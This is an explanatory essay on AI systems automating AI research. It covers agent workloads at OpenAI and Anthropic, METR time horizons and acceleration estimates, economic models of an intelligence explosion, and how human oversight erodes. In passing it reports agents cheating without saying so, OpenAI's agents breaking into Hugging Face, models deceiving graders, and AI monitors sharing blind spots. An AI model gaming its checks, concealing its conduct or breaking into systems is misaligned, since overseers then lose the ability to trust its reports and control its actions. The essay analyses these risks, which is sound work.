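Still, people often have to step in. Among the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another instance of Claude judged which attempts succeeded.

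People also still have to decide which results to trust, which is harder because agents sometimes cheat without saying so.

### The April 2026 experiment

The best evidence that AI can design experiments comes from a project Anthropic published in April 2026. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day need to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

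The researchers measured success between two fixed points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again.

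The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. That makes the comparison less impressive as a measure of skill, but this may not matter to a company, because it can run many agents at once and $18,000 is a modest research budget.

The limits of the result matter more. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method. An automatic score lets agents try one idea after another without asking anyone, but much research has no such score. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, perhaps because the agents had found methods that suited the test set-up better than the underlying problem.

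### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement too. Favaro and Clark's team collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

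The researchers had chosen badly in all of these moments, so the test compared the models only with poor human decisions. To check the judge, the team ran the same test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

If both sets are typical and a researcher's choice is poor in a fraction x of cases, the model does better in 0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) of all cases. This exceeds one half only when x is above about 0.68, so a researcher who handed every such decision to the model would gain only if more than two thirds of their own choices were poor. That is unlikely for anyone Anthropic employs. The model would be more useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher could tell when to take its advice.

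The rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that models are improving at this. But both figures are based on a small sample, and the model used as the judge came from the same company as the models it judged.

### Choosing problems and deciding what to release

People still make most of the large decisions. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that the company's agents produce. This is limited evidence that the agents do little planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But Favaro and Clark also describe large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

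Favaro and Clark argue that this weakness may hold AI back less than people expect. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Running many small experiments can also make up for some lack of judgement, since a company can try ten ideas instead of picking the best one. But each experiment uses compute, and a company without enough of it still needs somebody who can pick the best ideas.

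People still make some of the decisions in AI development. For example, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But people increasingly use information from AI to make such decisions. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models".

### Agent-workdays and the research intern

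In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours making a discovery. OpenAI also found that each researcher who runs experiments was running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It acknowledges that its compute had also grown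 a great deal, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The word "intern" fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, because people define the tasks and check on progress.

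### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how large a task AI can handle is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not to how long the model works.

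Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The increase in that second year was eightfold, which means the horizon doubled every four months. METR had earlier found that it doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024. At that pace it would grow only about 3.3-fold in a year.

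Researchers disagree about how much the trend has changed. Epoch AI found that it sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody will check, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, read off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon is always much shorter, and more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. The trend looks the same at either success rate.

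METR is also running out of hard tasks. In January 2026 it went from having 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more to having 31. But a few months later it could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure.

Another problem is that AI is best at software tasks with clear right answers. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks, the standard tests built from such tasks, may not raise productivity in real work. They cite a 2026 study of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. The study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, found that the people who maintain the programs would reject many of the proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

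### Do people know how much AI helps them?

One way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median estimates were that AI made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

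In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They were 19% slower with AI, yet believed it had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

That trial tested much weaker systems, and METR tried to repeat it. In February 2026, METR reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thought AI was probably helping developers more by then, but it couldn't say how much.

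A METR researcher then tried a cheaper method, using records of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff worked with a coding agent. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without help. METR's analysis, also from February 2026, found that tasks would have taken an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as long without the agent, a range too wide to settle much. The analysis also covered only tasks for which people had chosen to use the agent.

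Published examples of AI doing research are also hard to generalise from because, as METR noted in July 2026, people mostly report the successes.

### An outside look at Anthropic

These methods all measure the work that goes into AI development. Another approach is to measure whether models are improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with about two and a half full-time staff, about 15 interviews and a lot of internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

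The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

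The acceleration is clear only when unreleased internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described.)

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI's help alone would have taken it to 1.8. This is the least certain step. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI wrote very little of the companies' code, so progress can nearly double for other reasons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the new acceleration.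 But METR has not published its reasons for crediting AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than trusting only Anthropic's.

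Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its research, even though companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate its usefulness. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that mark, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

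### What a doubling implies

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. Compute has not sped up, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to contribute half, then methods must go from 0.5 to 1.5 for the total to go from 1 to 2, which is three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simple model she uses, these matter equally:

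rate of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With no extra compute, doubling the rate therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster, so Cotra estimates about ten times. That is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times.

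Other estimates differ greatly from hers. The Redwood Research essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about 5 times faster would be enough to double progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which the essay interprets as about 40 times. The answer depends on how much a shortage of compute holds researchers back, which is also central to whether AI progress could run away.

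People were still essential to AI development at Anthropic in October 2026, even though the work was moving at twice its earlier pace. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

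## Could AI that builds AI improve explosively?

A machine's ability to design better machines doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one. Suppose a system builds a successor that is 10% better than itself, the successor builds one that is 5% better again, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Each system is better than the one that built it, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

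Researchers now usually use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether one happens depends on whether the gains grow or shrink with each round of AI building better AI, and on how long each round takes. Economists' models of growth in whole economies can be applied to this question, but there is little good data to put into them.

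### More researchers from the same chips

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems take over research work, enlarging the research workforce. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. For example, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Most fields have no such loop, since a better heart drug, for instance, doesn't give the laboratory more pharmacologists.

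The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could produce 20 million days' worth of research every day, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that all the capacity goes to research.

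The analysis focuses on software because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let E stand for research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, and ignore compute and data for the moment:

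dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per month or year:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace, and if it is lower, the pace less than doubles because some of the new researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so progress slows whenever β is above zero. This is why many fields have needed more and more researchers to maintain their pace.

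Full automation changes E. If software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, labour is proportional to software quality, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Over the long run, doubling research labour multiplies software quality by 2^r. If r is above 1, doubling the labour more than doubles the quality, which in turn supplies more than twice the labour, so progress accelerates.

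In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. The second doubling would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, and nine of them take

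4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Now suppose λ is half as large, 0.70, while β stays at 1.01. The growth rate falls with every doubling, so successive doublings take 4.5, 5.6, 6.9 months and so on. The table compares this case and the original with a third, in which both exponents are half their original values.

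| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% as long as the last | 25 months | 3.4 times today's |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% as long as the last | 9 years | a seventh of today's |

The top two rows have the same r, but the acceleration is much gentler in the second because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they never got in each other's way. So the 17 months is best treated as an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast.

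### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues took their exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an essay that Epoch AI published. Ho and Whitfill call the high values of λ unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

They estimated r by comparing the rate of software improvement in three fields with growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but those for computer vision and reinforcement learning run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. The data for the latter two fields are therefore compatible with either an explosion or progress that slowly fades.

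Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year (a tripling), compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85, and about two thirds of the research money went on compute. If software progress was steady, r is the growth in output divided by the growth in inputs:

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

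That is just below the threshold. Both measures leave out relevant research. A count of language papers misses the work in computer vision that inspired a technique used in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI's researchers also draw on university research. Outside research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

Rising compute probably pushes the estimates the other way. Companies trained on more and more chips over the period, and some inventions are of little use without them. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains at high compute than at low compute. Crediting such gains entirely to software overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

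*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

Existing estimates of r are also based on how efficiently AI systems train, but the model requires a measure of how efficiently they run, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Efficient training mostly yields smarter systems rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak AI system from 2019, would make little difference to the world. By the same reasoning, a few very capable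 systems might achieve things that millions of weaker ones could not, in which case the estimates are too low.

### Experiments need compute

Ho and Whitfill suggest multiplying r by labour's share of research spending, about a third, if AI increases research labour but not the compute for experiments. This lowers all their estimates of r to below 1.

That correction assumes an intermediate case, in which extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace much experimentation, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1, as before. If σ is below 1, research in their model eventually stalls for lack of compute unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get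 easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and people from 2014 to 2024, and their two models gave incompatible answers. In the simpler model, σ is 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. In the other, which assumes useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, σ is about zero, so labour can't replace compute.

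Both answers come from the same 27 data points. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as expected if the two are substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu had no real figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that their second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time.

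So much depends on whether experiments must grow as the largest models do. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI might get better at this, though a small test may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for the test and the full-sized model in the same proportion.

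Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling may be high. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, compute stays fixed, and labour grows to L times its present amount. A common formula gives the speed-up in research as

(½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that the two inputs need each other. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero. The ceiling is then 2^5, or 32, if ρ is −0.2, and only 2 if ρ is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for the milder value. A thirtyfold acceleration would be an explosion by most people's standards and a twofold one would not, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ.

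Compute isn't fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a company with better models can earn or raise the money to buy more chips. This would loosen the constraint gradually, over years.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this limit with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Much of AI research can work the same way, because an agent can change some code and soon see whether training got faster. In biology, however, the answer may have to come from a laboratory or a clinical trial.

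For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind. AI could therefore improve very rapidly at optimising code and proving theorems while improving much more slowly at running a factory or developing a drug. This is only partly reassuring for people worried about losing control, because breaking into computers is also digital work with quick feedback.

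Some research tasks, such as deciding which problems are worth working on, may stay with people for a long time. If people do a share s of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s. This limit is tenfold if people keep a tenth of the work and a hundredfold if they keep a hundredth. An explosion therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking as AI improves.

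*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which every 1% of technological progress shrinks the human-only share by a fixed percentage. Chan and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson and others showing that, if AI improves chips as well as software, automation can in principle advance quickly enough to prevent a bottleneck. These results come from mathematical models rather than measurements. Researchers don't yet know which tasks will take longest to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

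The same arithmetic applies to the software. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI makes that one free, training costs fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", which could look very much like the start of an explosion. Progress would accelerate while AI used up the improvements it is good at finding, then slow until AI could make progress on the rest.

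### The time it takes to go around the loop

In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while large training runs currently take three months or more. If the calculation continues past the ninth doubling, it reaches infinitely many doublings, and therefore infinitely good software, after 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months.

Nobody expects this to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that the differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

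If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, whether a month or a minute, only a finite number of generations can fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total improvement is finite, however large the steps become. Improvement could become infinite within a limited period only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period. Ord considers this highly unlikely.

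That still leaves room for very fast growth. If some measure of AI ability rose by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date. Ord therefore thinks the most likely form of explosive growth is faster than any steady exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

Developers could shorten the loop by using more efficient software to train models faster rather than to train better ones. If software becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues from past efficiency gains that both training runs and experiments could keep getting shorter. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, or make it cheaper to run, without retraining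 it from scratch.

Ord expects these methods to run into limits. The loops take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips, but the shortest ones affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up as machines replace people, settle at a much faster but constant rate of growth, and finally level off. It might level off well short of the limits of intelligence, because there is too little data or because neural networks aren't capable of more.

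His analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so measuring r above 1 for a year or two is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

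return to research × extra research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmarks. They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity, the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, is about 6.5. So the condition holds if an extra point of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing 4.7 with 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

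The best available figure is lower, at about a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude models gained 16 points after Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, and the company's staff later reported that their productivity had quadrupled (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

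This calculation is rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, but 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), written by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

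Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how fast AI would progress once it can fully automate AI research. They give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. They got these numbers by running a model many times with different settings. The settings are based on their own judgements, including a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all.

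In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorems, disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim "rests on undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, fail to overcome the case for scepticism.

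Thorstad is right about where the burden of proof lies. The growth assumptions in the newer models are explicit, which is an improvement, but the numbers are still poor. The strong claim he attacks requires r to stay above 1 through an enormous range of improvement, and the estimates can't establish that it is above 1 today. His criticism has less force against the weaker claim that AI progress might run several times faster for a year or two, because that would require only a few doublings before some bottleneck took hold.

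### Losing control at a steady pace

People could lose control of AI without an explosion. The argument requires AI systems to surpass people and then resist or escape correction, which could happen at a constant rate of progress. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines two existing trends. The compute available for AI doubles about every seven months, and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight. Together, these trends double effective compute every 3.7 months, and if both hold, it grows roughly 800-fold in three years. An r below 1 doesn't prevent AI from surpassing people either. In the table's slow case, the software still becomes 512 times better, as it does in the fast case, but this takes nine years.

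Some ways of losing control depend very little on how fast AI improves. A company that hands its decisions to AI because AI decides better and more cheaply will do so whether the technology took three or thirty years to arrive. People can also fall behind in checking what AI systems do even if AI doesn't improve explosively. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would write around 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read.

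Explosive improvement wouldn't necessarily mean that people lose control. It might produce vast numbers of cheap systems no cleverer than their developers, or systems that are brilliant at optimising code but not much else. Well-aligned systems might even help people keep control.

An explosion would leave developers less time to find and fix problems. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast even if it jumped to ten times the human pace and then stayed there. Suppose a developer needs six months to discover that its models have learned to deceive their graders, work out why and correct the training. At ten times today's pace, the models would meanwhile advance by what now takes five years, and the correction may no longer work on the systems that exist by then.

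## How would automated AI development take decisions out of human hands?

OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI systems do most of the work of developing AI. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) thinks the public doesn't know this and would try to stop it if it did. She describes the job that would remain for a person in charge of AI research. They would receive an AI-written report on the newest models, and the next one would arrive almost before they had finished reading it. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents would pursue lines of research that the world's leading experts don't understand. According to the AI-written summary, work that used to take two years would now take two weeks.

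Piper's evidence comes largely from the companies. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. She says the handover is planned for "next spring", a year earlier than OpenAI's target of March 2028. Her title also goes further than her evidence, because the companies plan to hand over the work but say they want to keep control. Pachocki writes that the core challenge is to automate research in a way that "leaves the future in humanity's hands".

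But people who want to keep control of AI development could still lose it through a series of sensible decisions.

### Reading less of the work

Suppose a company's staff read every line of code before using it. AI then increases the amount of code eightfold, as Anthropic says happened at its own company, but the staff can read only as much as before. They now read one eighth of the code. If output rises eightfold again, they will read one sixty-fourth, or less than 2%.

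Spot checks are fairly good at finding faults that recur but poor at finding rare ones. If the staff pick their eighth at random and recognise any fault they see, they have a 12.5% chance of finding a fault that occurs in only one place. If it occurs in ten unrelated places, they have about a 74% chance of finding at least one instance (1 − (7/8)^10).

Staff at a sensible company would read the code that controls training and security, and skip the code that draws charts. But in a large codebase written mostly by AI, they might have to ask an AI system which parts are important.

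Code is also easier to check than most research, because people can run it and see whether it works. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a large, dangerous one. Researchers can't safely check the answer by running the large model without restrictions and watching what it does.

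They argue that training makes the remaining errors on such tasks harder to find. If developers reward work that human judges approve of, training tends to remove the errors that judges notice and leave the ones they overlook. Reviewers may also not think to look for some errors, because a human colleague would never make them. And a reviewer with a hundred papers to read will read each one less carefully.

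### Losing the skill to judge it

Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the expertise and the opportunity to identify and fix problems. Remarks Anthropic collected from its staff in 2026 suggest how this might begin. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help getting a script to run. Those favours presumably also taught people how their colleagues' systems worked.

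A few remarks from one company don't show that its researchers are getting worse at their jobs. Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Very few can still write the machine code that a processor runs, because a compiler produces it for them. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and people have tested the common compilers for decades, whereas an AI agent makes choices that somebody has to be able to judge.

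It isn't clear where the next generation of such people would come from. According to Anthropic, its employees usually start with tasks someone else has specified, then design their own approach to a goal, and only at the most senior levels decide which problems are worth working on. AI is taking over this work in roughly the same order. A company can rely for some years on senior researchers who developed their judgement by doing the work, but their successors may never have done it.

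### AI systems that check AI systems

When people can't read everything, they can have AI read it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that using AI to monitor AI agents is now common and that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If each checker misses 10% of errors, two checkers whose mistakes are unrelated will together miss only 1%. But copies of one model that all overlook the same errors will still miss 10%, however many the company adds.

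There is some direct evidence of shared blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are AI models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in words. The researchers built oracles from two models with odd fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with the model it was examining, but caught the other fixation. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word.

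These quirks were deliberate and harmless, so we can't infer from the experiment how often AI systems share faults that arise in ordinary training. But the result is some reason to build the checker from a different model. That should help, though probably less than having people from different professions check each other's work, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods.

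Bowkis and colleagues see the same problem when a developer adds up the evidence that a new model is safe. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent studies, it would pass all ten about once in a thousand times. But suppose the studies all depend on one assumption about how models behave, and the dangerous model would pass every study if that assumption were false. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the model would pass all ten at least 10% of the time, about a hundred times as often. A developer who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident, even if the uncertainty reported in each study were correct.

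Science has usually recovered from such mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that an aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on recovering in this way, because a misaligned system wrongly judged safe may be put to work before anyone finds the error. Their argument is about later systems, whose first serious failure might be irreversible. It seems too pessimistic if applied to present models, whose misconduct, as they acknowledge, is often easy to catch. OpenAI, for example, had the chance to learn from what went wrong after the Hugging Face break-in.

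### Flaws that pass to successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mostly check the output of an expanding "virtual lab" of AI systems. The rare misalignment in today's models could then become more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control.

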